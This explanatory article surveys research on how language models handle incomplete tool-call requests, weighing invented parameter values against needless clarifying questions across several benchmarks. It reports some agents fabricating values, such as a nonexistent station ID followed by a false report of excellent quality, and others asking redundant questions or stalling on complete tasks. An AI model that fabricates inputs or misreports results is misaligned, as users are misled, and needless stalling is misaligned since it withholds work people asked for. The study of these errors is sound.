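# Invented values and needless questions when language models handle incomplete requests

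## What are the two errors, and when is a request incomplete?

To do anything outside the conversation, such as booking a room or fetching a report from an accounting system, a large language model has to send an instruction to another program. That instruction needs specific values, such as a date, a customer or a dollar amount, but people are seldom that precise. If a user leaves out a date, the model may make one up, which is an invented value. The model may also ask a needless question when the user has already supplied everything. Fixing one of these errors can easily make the other worse.

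### Tool calls and schemas

The instruction, known as a tool call, is structured text that names a function and gives values for its parameters. A developer tells the model which functions exist by supplying a schema for each, a machine-readable description that lists the parameters, their types and which are required. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the exchange. An application sends the model the user's message and the schemas, and the model returns a call. The application runs the call and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its answer.

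In *LLM+Reasoning+Planning for Supporting Incomplete User Queries in Presence of APIs*, Agarwal, Sreepathy and colleagues (2024) use the request "Show me my profit and loss report" to illustrate a pipeline that joins a language model to a planner. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Their report tool needs a start date and an end date, but the request contains neither.

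Both dates are required parameters, which means the tool cannot run without them. An optional parameter is one the user can leave out, sometimes because the tool has a default for it. Glama's *Get Profit & Loss Report*, a directory entry for a third-party tool that connects models to the QuickBooks accounting software, lists the two dates as required and the output format as optional, with a default of "markdown", a simple text format. A user can therefore leave out the format without making the request incomplete.

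### The two errors

A request is complete if the user has stated each required value or the system can infer it, look it up or take it from a default. If even one required value can't be obtained in any of these ways, the request is incomplete. In either case, the model can call the tool or ask the user a question.

| | The model calls the tool | The model asks the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete:** "Show me my profit and loss report for March to May 2023" | Right, if the call uses those dates | Needless question: "Which period do you want?" |
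| **Incomplete:** "Show me my profit and loss report" | Invented value: a call for, say, January to December 2024 | Right: "Which period do you want?" |

The question has the same wording in both rows, and whether it is right to ask it depends only on the request. A single ask rate, the share of all requests on which a system asks something, is therefore nearly useless as a measure of quality. A system that always asks will never invent a date, but it will also ask for one when the user has already given it.

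Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives an example of Claude inventing a value. A user asks "What's the weather?" without giving the location that the tool requires, and the model may call the tool with New York as the location. According to Anthropic, its Opus models are much more likely to notice a missing value and ask for it, while its Sonnet models might ask or might infer one.

Some invented values are harder to spot than a wrong city. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent in a system for analysing factory data. When asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent filled in the station identifier "BOND-1", which did not exist, so the query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean that no faults had occurred and reported excellent quality. The user had left nothing out, and the agent had access to the correct data. Invented values therefore also occur on complete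 requests, when a model writes an identifier from habit instead of looking it up.

An invented value may happen to be right. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models ask for what they need, still counts a lucky guess as an error because guessing will not keep working. Lucky guesses are common enough to distort results. *EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) gave agents office tasks with missing, redundant or conflicting information, and recorded whether each correct result was based on facts the agent had obtained. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the correct results were not based on such facts.

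A needless question is one whose answer is already available or would not change the right action. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, reports both kinds. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 23% were unrelated to any requirement, and only 24% were about something the user had omitted.

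Many bad calls involve neither error. For example, a model may read "March to May" as ending on 1 May, so the date has a source but is still wrong. Checking calls against the schema also catches few bad values, whatever their origin, because even an invented date can be a valid date. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited the failed calls of seven leading models and found that only 2.1% broke the schema. The rest had the right form but the wrong contents.

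### Where a value can come from

*Reverse Chain* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) fills a parameter from the user's words or the context if possible, then from the output of another tool, and asks the user if neither supplies a value. If we separate inference from what the user literally said and add defaults, a value has four legitimate sources: the user's literal words, inference, another tool's output and defaults.

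The most obvious source of a value is the user's own words. The request "Can I see my profit and loss statement from March to May 2023?" gives the start and end dates, and the model only has to put them into the tool's format.

A system can infer a missing value by combining the user's words with something else it knows, but only when these leave one answer. Agarwal and colleagues' pipeline turns "the previous quarter" into 07/01/2024 and 09/30/2024, which is correct for anyone asking in the last three months of 2024. This inference depends on today's date and a convention about quarters, and conventions differ. The examples that Agarwal and colleagues give their model also turn "fy21" into January to December 2021, which is wrong for a company whose financial year starts in July. Even Intuit, which makes QuickBooks, made a mistake in its tutorial *Run reports*, which introduces a sample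 report as covering the last quarter but then requests 1 January to 31 July 2015, a period of seven months.

The known facts may include the user's past behaviour. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, distinguishes between missing details that an agent can recover from the user's history and those that only the user can supply. Asking for a detail that the agent can recover is a needless question, even though the request leaves it out.

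A lookup uses one tool to fill a parameter of another. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user types "Please help Jack book a meeting room for 9am-10am". The booking tool needs Jack's employee number and a room number, which the user has no reason to know. One tool converts names to employee numbers and another recommends a free room, so the model doesn't need to ask. Asking when a lookup would do can even make the task fail. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year was meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent succeeded on the original request, where it asked nothing.

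A stated default is a value that the tool's documentation or schema supplies when nobody gives one, like "markdown" above. The report period can have one too. Intuit's tutorial shows a profit and loss request sent to QuickBooks with no dates, and the report that comes back covers 1 January to 5 February 2014. The probable reason, according to a developer on GitHub, is that the period defaults to "This Fiscal Year-to-date". Glama's listing for a different QuickBooks tool, *get_profit_loss*, accordingly marks both dates as optional.

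So the request "Show me my profit and loss report" is incomplete for one tool and complete for another that does the same job. Whether a request is complete depends on the tools available. Agarwal and colleagues likewise treat a request to book a flight that names both airports as incomplete if the booking tool also needs a travel date.

A default lets the tool run but doesn't ensure that users get what they wanted. The developer on GitHub had asked for the last fiscal quarter, but a software library dropped that setting, so the developer got the year-to-date report instead. A model that relies on a default should at least name the period in its answer.

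How strictly to apply these sources is open to dispute. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, includes a grading prompt that counts "typical defaults" and "obvious" values as hallucinated unless a permitted source explicitly mentions them. That seems right, since a documented default is a source but a model's guess that most people want the current year is not. The prompt also accepts only values that appear verbatim. Read literally, that would reject 07/01/2024 as a rendering of "the previous quarter". This strictness may suit a grader looking for errors, but as a general definition it would count ordinary understanding as invention, and a model that followed it would keep asking for dates it had already been given.

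### When a question is right

If any of the four sources supplies the value, asking the user adds nothing and takes up their time. If none does, the model can get the value only from the user. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of the request "fill up my car", for which the tool needs an amount of fuel. Qwen3-8B asked how many liters, and the evaluation counted this as correct. Arguably, "fill up" does state an amount, a full tank. If the model also had a tool that reports how much more the tank can hold, the question would be needless.

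Sources can also fail by contradicting one another. In one case from *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, a traveller claims a four-hour delay while the airline's system shows 45 minutes. Under the rubric, the agent should clarify before doing anything irreversible. Agents also lose marks for asking several questions when a single tool call would have settled the matter, so the rubric penalises both errors.

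Some missing values do not matter yet, or at all. In a pizza order from *ClarQ-LLM*, the customer has to choose a sauce only for the pepperoni pizza, not for the breakfast pizza. Yu and colleagues find the same structure in cloud-network tools, where one field is required only when another has a particular value. Xu and colleagues offer a general test, which is to vary the unknown fact and see whether the required output changes. If it never changes, the agent has no reason to ask.

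In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether a missing detail matters by deleting it from a working request and running agents several times on what remains. They class the detail as critical if every attempt fails, and the gap as "benign" if the agents always succeed and reach the same end state. This measures consequences directly, but the result depends on which agents are used. If they all happen to make the same guess, a real gap will look harmless. Some deletions leave no gap. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a complete but different request, for all users.

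### Missing and ambiguous

"Show me my profit and loss report" is missing a value. "Show me last quarter's report" can instead be ambiguous if the company's financial quarters don't match the calendar, because "last quarter" could then mean either of two periods. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an ambiguous request as one that supports several reasonable interpretations, and a request with missing information as one that omits a key requirement. Gan and colleagues discuss the example "Tell me about the source of the Nile", which could concern the river or a board game of that name.

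A request may turn out to be ambiguous only after the model looks something up. In an example from Xu and colleagues, "Return the shirt I bought last week" seems complete until the model finds three shirts in the order history.

Researchers use "underspecification" in different ways, so results about "underspecified" requests are not always comparable. Pu and colleagues use it for missing information and distinguish it from ambiguity, while Huang and colleagues use it for both. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies it to requests that have several possible interpretations given the available information.

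Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguity or missing information is harder for a model to notice. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), ambiguity tends to be easier to notice because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas missing information leaves no trace. Pu and colleagues observed something closer to the reverse. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail entirely could help them notice that something was missing. Tool calling may explain part of the difference, because a schema lists the values a tool requires and a model can check the request against it, whereas a doctor's incomplete case notes come with no such list.

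Huang and colleagues' results partly fit this reading. Across goals, context and constraints, missing information lowered agents' success more than ambiguity did. But nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask still failed the task. The researchers then estimated the results if every agent that asked had received full information. In that estimate, ambiguity became more damaging than missing information for goals. The gap between the two narrowed for context and barely changed for constraints, such as a rule against opening certain files.

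### From slots to tool calls

Older dialogue systems used forms to handle missing values such as the date. Each task had a set of slots, one for every value it needed. The simplest systems followed a fixed rule: they asked for a value whenever a required slot was empty, and queried the database once all were full. Such a system could misrecognize a date, but it never needed to make one up. It was also rigid, since somebody had to write the form for each task beforehand. Agarwal and colleagues make a similar criticism of AutoConcierge, a more recent system that detects missing information only for a goal fixed in advance.

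Later systems used trained models for much of this work and kept the slots. In *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, Hudeček and Dušek (2023) used general-purpose language models for both of the usual steps, first updating the "belief state" (the running record of slots and their values) and then writing the reply. On MultiWOZ, a standard collection of task dialogues, ChatGPT got the whole belief state right on 13% of turns, or 27% when it saw a few examples, against 60% for the best specialised system. When it was given the correct belief state, its rate of successful dialogues rose from 31% to 47% without examples and from 44% to 68% with them. Much of the trouble therefore lay in filling the slots, though these results from 2023 models are long out of date.

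Direct tool calling removes the separate record. One model reads the conversation and writes the finished call, so no program in between can check a form for a blank start date and apply the old rule. Instead, the model chooses between asking and calling as it generates text. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4, when calling functions directly, asked unnecessary questions about complete requests and made up values for incomplete ones.

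## How often do models make each error, and how is that measured?

Recent models make both errors often enough to matter. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on two versions of the same requests, one complete and one missing something the model needed. The models acted on 22% to 48% of the incomplete versions and failed to act on 2% to 17% of the complete ones. Many better-known tests measure neither error because of how researchers build and mark them.

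### Testing by deletion

Testers usually make an incomplete request by deleting a value from a complete one. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) turned "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" into "What is the weather?", which leaves the weather tool without a location. The paper started with 575 complete requests and produced 599 incomplete ones, because a request with several values can yield more than one incomplete version. Deletion is convenient because the tester knows exactly what is missing, and so what a good question would ask for.

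A fair test includes both incomplete and complete requests. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by always asking for clarification or by never asking. Treviño and colleagues asked each model whether a request contained enough information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified 42% of the incomplete requests but also judged 6% of the complete ones to be incomplete. GPT-4o identified only 18% of the incomplete requests and misjudged almost none of the complete ones. Both models date from 2024, but models that catch more incomplete requests typically also raise more false alarms.

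Liu and Han combine the two sides into one number, which they call decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of complete requests on which the model acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

A model that always acts scores 100% on the first share and 0% on the second, so its decision accuracy is 50%. A model that always asks also scores 50%. A model can do better only by telling the two kinds of request apart.

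### The Berkeley leaderboard

Liu and Han took their pairs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely cited ranking of models by how well they call tools. Its multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which a scripted user gives instructions involving simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. The 200 "base" conversations contain everything the model needs. The 200 "missing parameter" conversations are copies with a value removed from one of the user's messages and supplied in the next. Another 200 are missing a tool instead of a value, and the last 200 are complete but much longer.

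In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran a range of models, including two recent Claude models, on this test. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of conversations each model passed. The third shows how often each model asked a question instead of calling a tool in the base conversations, where all but 3 of the 734 turns require a call.

| Model | Base | Missing parameter | Base turns with a question instead of a call |
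|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 55.5 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 42.5 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 35.5 | 28 |

The last column is a fair estimate of how often models ask needless questions, and the rates are low. Sonnet 5.5 asked on under 1% of these turns and Qwen3-8B on about 4%. But this setting is easy because the scripted users state every value outright, so the model seldom has to infer anything.

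The leaderboard never scores the turn on which a value is missing, so Sonnet's 16-point drop between the first two columns is not the rate at which it invents values. After each turn, the leaderboard's checker compares the state of the simulated services with the state that a reference solution produces. When the right response is a question, the reference solution contains no calls, and the checker skips the turn. Liu and Han found that the developers added a check for such turns in October 2024 and removed it eight days later. The developers said they would instead assess whether a model performs correctly once it has the missing information.

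This produces some odd results. In one conversation, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 without naming the company, and names Apple in the next message. GPT-5.4, which Liu and Han had instructed not to ask questions, tried to buy shares with the made-up symbol "PROM". The simulated exchange rejected the order, so nothing changed, and the model passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and bought the shares, which left it nothing to do on the next turn. It failed because the checker required a call on that turn.

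A model can also lose credit on the leaderboard for asking a question. The scripted user never replies to questions, and a model that makes no call on a turn that needs one fails the whole conversation. For example, a model that asks for the company's name, receives "Apple" and then asks for confirmation gets no answer and fails.

A model can therefore score well while hardly ever asking. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, from a family of models that Salesforce trained specifically to call tools, has the best scores in the table but asked on only 26 of the roughly 200 turns with a missing value. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, an xLAM-2 model passed 71.8% of all the multi-turn conversations but asked something in only 19.5% of those with a missing parameter. Qwen3-8B asked in 84% of them but passed only 39.4% overall.

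Liu and Han score the turn that the leaderboard skips. They looked at 223 pairs in which the user wants the model to change something, for example by placing an order or writing a file, and recorded whether the model tried to make the change. Looking something up first doesn't count as trying. A value is missing in 107 pairs and a tool in the other 116, so the last column gives decision accuracy for missing values alone.

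| Model | Leaderboard score on the incomplete versions | Acts when complete | Holds back when something is missing | Decision accuracy | Decision accuracy, missing values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
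| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 70.1 |

GPT-5.4 has the best decision accuracy but ranks sixth of seven on the leaderboard's own score. Apart from the small Gemma model, the models are about equally good at telling the two versions apart, and differ mainly in how readily they act. GPT-5.4 acts less often than the others on both versions, while Qwen3.6-27B acts on nearly everything.

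These figures only approximate the rates of invented values and needless questions. A model that holds back on a complete request may be refusing, or may have stopped after a lookup. A model that acts when a tool is missing may have found another way to do the job. The closest measure of invented values comes from 184 of the missing-parameter conversations. On the turn with the missing value, GPT-5.4 tried to change something 11.4% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 21.7% of the time. The true rates are probably higher, because in more than a third of these conversations the user only wants something looked up, and the measure misses values invented for a lookup, such as a city, since a lookup changes nothing.

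Liu and Han also showed that one added instruction can reduce one error while increasing the other. When they told GPT-5.4 to act and not to ask questions, it acted on 97.8% of the complete versions, up from 83.4%, but held back on only 65.9% of the incomplete ones, down from 78.0%. Its decision accuracy barely changed, but its leaderboard score on the missing-parameter conversations rose from 31.5% to 45.0%, mostly because it stopped going silent on later turns. Tuning a model to this leaderboard will therefore tend to make it less likely to ask.

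Telling a model to ask before guessing can help on incomplete requests more than it hurts on complete ones. When Liu and Han gave Gemma 4 31B this instruction, it refrained from acting on 70.9% of the incomplete versions, up from 59.2%, and acted on 95.1% of the complete ones, down from 97.8%. Decision accuracy improved by 4.5 points, but the leaderboard score for missing parameters rose by only half a point, and the scores on the two complete categories fell.

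Kovalenko and Redchych tried letting the scripted user reply. The user answers "yes" or "no" when the model proposes an action, and otherwise repeats the request. With these replies, Haiku 5.5's missing-parameter score rose from 42.5% to 50.0%, and its average over all four categories rose from 49.1% to 53.5%. None of the replies contains a missing value, so they helped by getting the model to continue after it had stopped. Qwen3-8B received more replies than Haiku but did not improve on average, because it often failed to act on them.

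### How much asking helps on longer tasks

The Berkeley requests are short commands, and most of what they can lose is a single value. The work people give to agents has more ways of being incomplete. LHAW, the test that Pu and colleagues at the company Scale AI published in February 2026, covers four:

- **Goal:** what to produce. "Write the summary" doesn't specify the length or the audience.
- **Constraint:** the rules to follow. "List top customers" could mean by revenue or by number of orders.
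- **Input:** where to find the material. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't give its location.
- **Context:** background knowledge. "Send the report to the team" assumes that the agent knows which team.

Pu and colleagues took tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which covers tool use across many services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing code. A language model identified details that could be deleted from each task. It rated how much harm a wrong value would do (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability). The best candidates for deletion were details with a high criticality × (1 − guessability).

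These ratings are only predictions, so the researchers checked them with the trial runs described earlier. A deletion is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, and "benign" if the agents always succeed. The finished test has 285 shortened tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

The agents attempted these tasks with and without a tool for asking the user. The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas, where a model succeeds on a task if at least one of its three runs succeeds.

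| Model | Original task | Shortened, cannot ask | Shortened, can ask | Runs with a question | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 0.15 |

The scores in the first column are perfect because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three models could do. The other figures are approximate because the paper's tables disagree in places. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from asking is 26 points in one table and 31 in another, and the number of questions listed for Sonnet 4.5 implies that it asked in about 56% of its runs, not 73%.

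Losing one or two details cut success by about half, and being able to ask questions recovered more than half of that loss for most models. Nearly all of the recovery came from the outcome-critical tasks, where Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14% to 70%. There was little to recover on the benign tasks, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on them when it could ask, though the difference was only two tasks out of 20. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 37% of the tasks that had lost a constraint, compared with 92% of those that had lost only context, although there were few of the latter.

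The last column shows the gain in success divided by the total number of questions asked. Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked so many more questions that it gained less than half as much per question.

GPT-5.2's extra questions may not have been needless, because every task in this comparison was missing something. LHAW reports no ask rate for the original, complete tasks, so it can't measure needless questions directly. The nearest substitute is its use of a language model to judge the transcripts. The judge rated the asking excessive in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 15% for Opus 4.5 and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also rated Gemini 3 Flash as asking too little in 31% of the runs in which that model asked anything.

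A model's ask rate on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its rate on another. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its runs on office tasks but in only 11% on code repair, where the option to ask didn't improve its success rate. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its code repair runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. On the office tasks, it asked in 87% of runs, but its success rate rose by only 6.5 points. The difficulty of the office tasks doesn't fully explain this small gain, because on the outcome-critical ones GPT-5.2 succeeded 17% of the time when it could ask, compared with 54% on the original versions.

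Pu and colleagues also tested whether a model asks fewer questions when a description of the user suggests that their time is valuable. They gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions and measured its average partial credit on MCP-Atlas, which was 39.3% without questions.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
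| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Compared with runs that had no user description, Sonnet asked 80 more questions when the user was described as attentive, but gained only 2.3 points. When the user was described as busy, it asked 62 fewer and lost 6.6 points. So most of the benefit came from the first hundred or so questions. Sonnet was also somewhat selective about which questions it dropped. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the deletion was outcome-critical and the user attentive, and 0.22 when the deletion was benign and the user busy.

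Pu and colleagues compared deleting a detail with replacing it with a vague phrase. In one office task, the instruction to colour some cells "skyblue (#87CEEB)" became "a specific shade of blue". On roughly 230 shortened office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6% of the time when the detail was deleted and 19.2% of the time when it was replaced with a vague phrase. With generic phrases such as "an appropriate color", the success rate was 27.5%, about the same as with deletion. This fits the researchers' observation that vague wording leads models to guess confidently, but they tested only one model on one set of tasks. The result suggests that tests built purely by deletion may be too easy, since real users are often vague.

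### What models put in the gap

When a model fills a gap, it could take a value from the wrong part of the conversation or make one up. *TOOLHAYSTACK* (Kwak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these two errors. Its conversations average 32 turns and mix several unrelated tasks, and in some of them the value needed for the final request never appears. The easy version of these conversations contains nothing that resembles the missing value, while the hard version contains similar-looking values from other tasks.

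GPT-4o scored 83% on short conversations that contained everything it needed, but 22% on the easy version and 20% on the hard one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 65% to 11% and 8%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74% to 0% on both. These models were released in 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

Among general-purpose models, over 75% of the failures on the easy version involved an invented value, one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. On the hard version, which included plausible wrong values that a model could use by mistake, invented values were still involved in 63% of failures for proprietary models and 77% for open ones. Some models filled the parameter with a random string, and others copied its default value, which is an error only if the tool's documentation doesn't offer that default.

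Among models specially trained for tool calls, only 43% of failures on the easy version involved an invented value, while 49% involved the wrong tool. Kwak and colleagues suggest that these models are more cautious about making up values. That is doubtful, because the percentages are shares of failures, not of requests, and all three models scored zero. They failed every time, though in more varied ways than the other models.

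### Lucky guesses

A test that checks only the final result will miss an invented value that happens to work. Treviño and colleagues found that on 33% of their incomplete requests, GPT-4o stated that it had enough information and then gave an answer that passed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 24%. For example, a model asked "How is the stock performance today?" without a company name might report on the S&P 500, the best-known index of American shares, and pass.

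Some of these successes may not be correct guesses. Other copies of GPT-4o graded each attempt using the user's request, the tool results and the final answer. The deleted value isn't listed among the graders' inputs. If the graders didn't have it, they may have accepted any sensible reading of the shortened request, including one the original user didn't intend. The 33% would then include leniently graded answers as well as lucky guesses.

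The success rate is a poor guide to whether a model notices gaps. GPT-4o succeeded on 36% of the incomplete requests and Claude on 31%, even though Claude noticed more than twice as many of the gaps. To catch invented values, a test has to check the call itself or the turn on which the model made it.

### Deletions that don't work

Deleting a value can create a new, valid task instead of leaving a gap, as with the request for users aged 18 to 34. Pu and colleagues looked for such cases among runs that all failed in the same way, and used a language model to judge whether the agents had fulfilled the shortened request. They threw out 18 of 233 candidates from the office tasks for this reason, or about 8%.

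In other cases, the value is still available elsewhere. Liu and Han checked by hand the 114 Berkeley pairs with a missing value and found that seven were faulty. In three, the user had given the value earlier in the conversation. In two, the "missing" value was the user's own ID, but the user was already logged in and the call didn't need it. In one, the deletion had changed nothing. A model that acts in these cases is right, but the test is designed to count acting as an error and a needless question as correct.

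In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) shortened requests by dropping details such as times and places. They kept a shortened request only if a language model judged that the agent could still infer each value from the conversation. If those judgments were right, no necessary information was missing. Even so, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0% to 24.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 44.9% to 28.6%. Yang and colleagues call this behaviour "underspecification", but the drop is not evidence that models invent values when information is missing. Part of the drop occurred because some agents stopped and waited for clarification they didn't need.

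How often a model makes each error also depends on how many of the requests are incomplete. Half of Liu and Han's requests are incomplete, as are all of LHAW's. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 1,000 real chatbot conversations, and 22.6% had at least one of six faults, most commonly underspecification. Suppose one request in five is incomplete and the rates in Liu and Han's table hold. In 100 requests, GPT-5.4 would wrongly hold back about 13 times and wrongly act about 4 times, while Qwen3.6-27B would wrongly hold back about twice and wrongly act about 9 times. GPT-5.4 has the better decision accuracy but would make more mistakes in total, 17 or 18 against 10 or 11. Whether that makes it worse depends on how much more harm a wrong action does than an unwanted pause.

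### Simulated users and unstable scores

Since real people are slow and expensive, most tests simulate the user, and the way they do so affects how useful asking appears. In LHAW, the user is a language model that has the original task and the deleted details. It answers questions about those details at once and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. A real user may be away from the keyboard or may not know the answer, so LHAW probably overstates the gains from asking, while the Berkeley test, whose user is silent, understates them. A simulated user can also make up an answer, as in the *PersonaCUABench* task where all four simulated users gave a year for which the website had no data.

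Questions are hard to count because the result depends on the rule used to detect them. Kovalenko and Redchych counted 143 turns on which Haiku 5.5 asked something instead of calling a tool. The count fell to 16 when they looked for a question only in the last sentence of each reply, because Haiku tends to ask and then add a closing remark. It rose to 186 with a looser rule that also counted words like "should".

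*Calibration is the Bottleneck* reports that GPT-5.4 asked in only 44% of the missing-parameter conversations, which could suggest that it guessed in the rest. But Liu and Han found that it rarely tried to change anything on the turn with the missing value. The way *Calibration is the Bottleneck* classifies replies may explain the difference. It sorts them by key phrases and gives refusals priority over questions, so a reply such as "I can't place the order without a stock symbol. Which one do you want?" would probably count as a refusal.

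Scores also vary from run to run. *Divergent Paths* (2026) ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, ten times on each of 400 Berkeley tasks, and on half of them it passed in some runs and failed in others. Scores also depend on the program that presents the tasks and carries out the calls. When *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the leaderboard's program with its own, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the multi-turn tasks rose from 36.3% to 61.4%. That difference is larger than any model's gap between complete and incomplete requests in the first table above, so a score on complete requests from one study can't be compared with a score on incomplete requests from another.

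## Why do models invent a value instead of leaving it out?

Researchers have proposed several causes but tested few directly. The strongest case is for incentives. Many tests give a guess a higher score than a question, and the ratings developers use in training may favour immediate answers. Explanations based on how models write calls, or on the examples they learn from, are plausible but have little evidence. Models may also detect that something is missing and answer anyway.

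### Fields that invite a value

A language model writes a tool call one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece to fit the text before it. Once it has written the name of the report tool and the label "start_date", only a date fits, and a question to the user would break the format. The model could have asked before it began the call, but now the most likely continuation is a plausible date, such as 1 January.

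Developers can also prevent a model from asking for missing information before it calls a tool. Some interfaces let them force the model to call a tool, and some let them require its output to include every required field with a value of the right type. With both settings on, a model that receives an incomplete request has to supply the missing value itself unless the schema allows an empty one. This follows from how the settings work, but it doesn't explain why models invent values when they are free to ask.

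In *SilentProbe*, a study of how commercial services handle bad values, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a search tool with twenty parameters for tasks that needed only three. Some models filled in fields whose values they couldn't know, such as the pagination cursor, which marks where the next page of results begins. Two models filled in a field of this kind in every call, while five never did. One model put an asterisk in every field it could see, although the schema mentions no such wildcard.

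An open field isn't enough to produce an invented value, since the twelve models didn't all behave alike. The models that filled in every field also supplied values the tasks didn't need. The format of a call may make invention easy, but something else must explain why only some models do it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly doubt that writing one word at a time is the root cause, since people also speak one word at a time.

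A bad value often produces no error that would prompt the model to ask the user. One service that Li and colleagues tested expected the job level "vp". A search for "vice_president" returned zero results and no error message. When a range of company sizes was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. The models noticed such silent failures in 12% of cases and repaired none of them.

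### Training examples that end in a call

A model that learns tool use from examples in which the assistant nearly always calls the supplied tool may learn to call it regardless of what the user has left out. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, suggests that training text in general has a similar effect, because people who don't know the answer to a question online usually post nothing, so models see few examples of "I don't know".

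Salesforce's xLAM models, which are specialised for tool calling, fit this explanation because they seldom ask about a missing value. But they also differ from general-purpose models in other ways. Training the same model with and without examples of missing values and comparing the results would be a better test.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model can learn to make things up even from training text that contains no errors. Their proof imagines a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model serves as the judge, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Leaving out some small corrections, they show that:

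error rate of what the model writes ≳ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, the model can judge them well and makes few errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

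The dates a user wants for a report are just as arbitrary, but the proof applies to such omitted values only by analogy. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error only if the prompt and response alone show that it is one. They exclude cases that depend on what the user had in mind, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines.

### Scores that reward guessing

The argument about scoring applies more easily to incomplete requests. Suppose users ask for a profit and loss report without giving the period, and 30% of them want the current year. A test gives 1 point for the right report and 0 for a wrong report, a question or an "I don't know". Over 100 such requests, a model that always guesses the current year earns 30 points, and a model that always asks earns none. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right would beat asking. Kalai and colleagues prove more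 generally that under this kind of scoring, declining to answer is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs λ points and a guess has probability p of being right, the guess earns on average:

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues propose that tests choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions and set the penalty at t/(1 − t). Guessing then pays only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The table shows the average score for a guess. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

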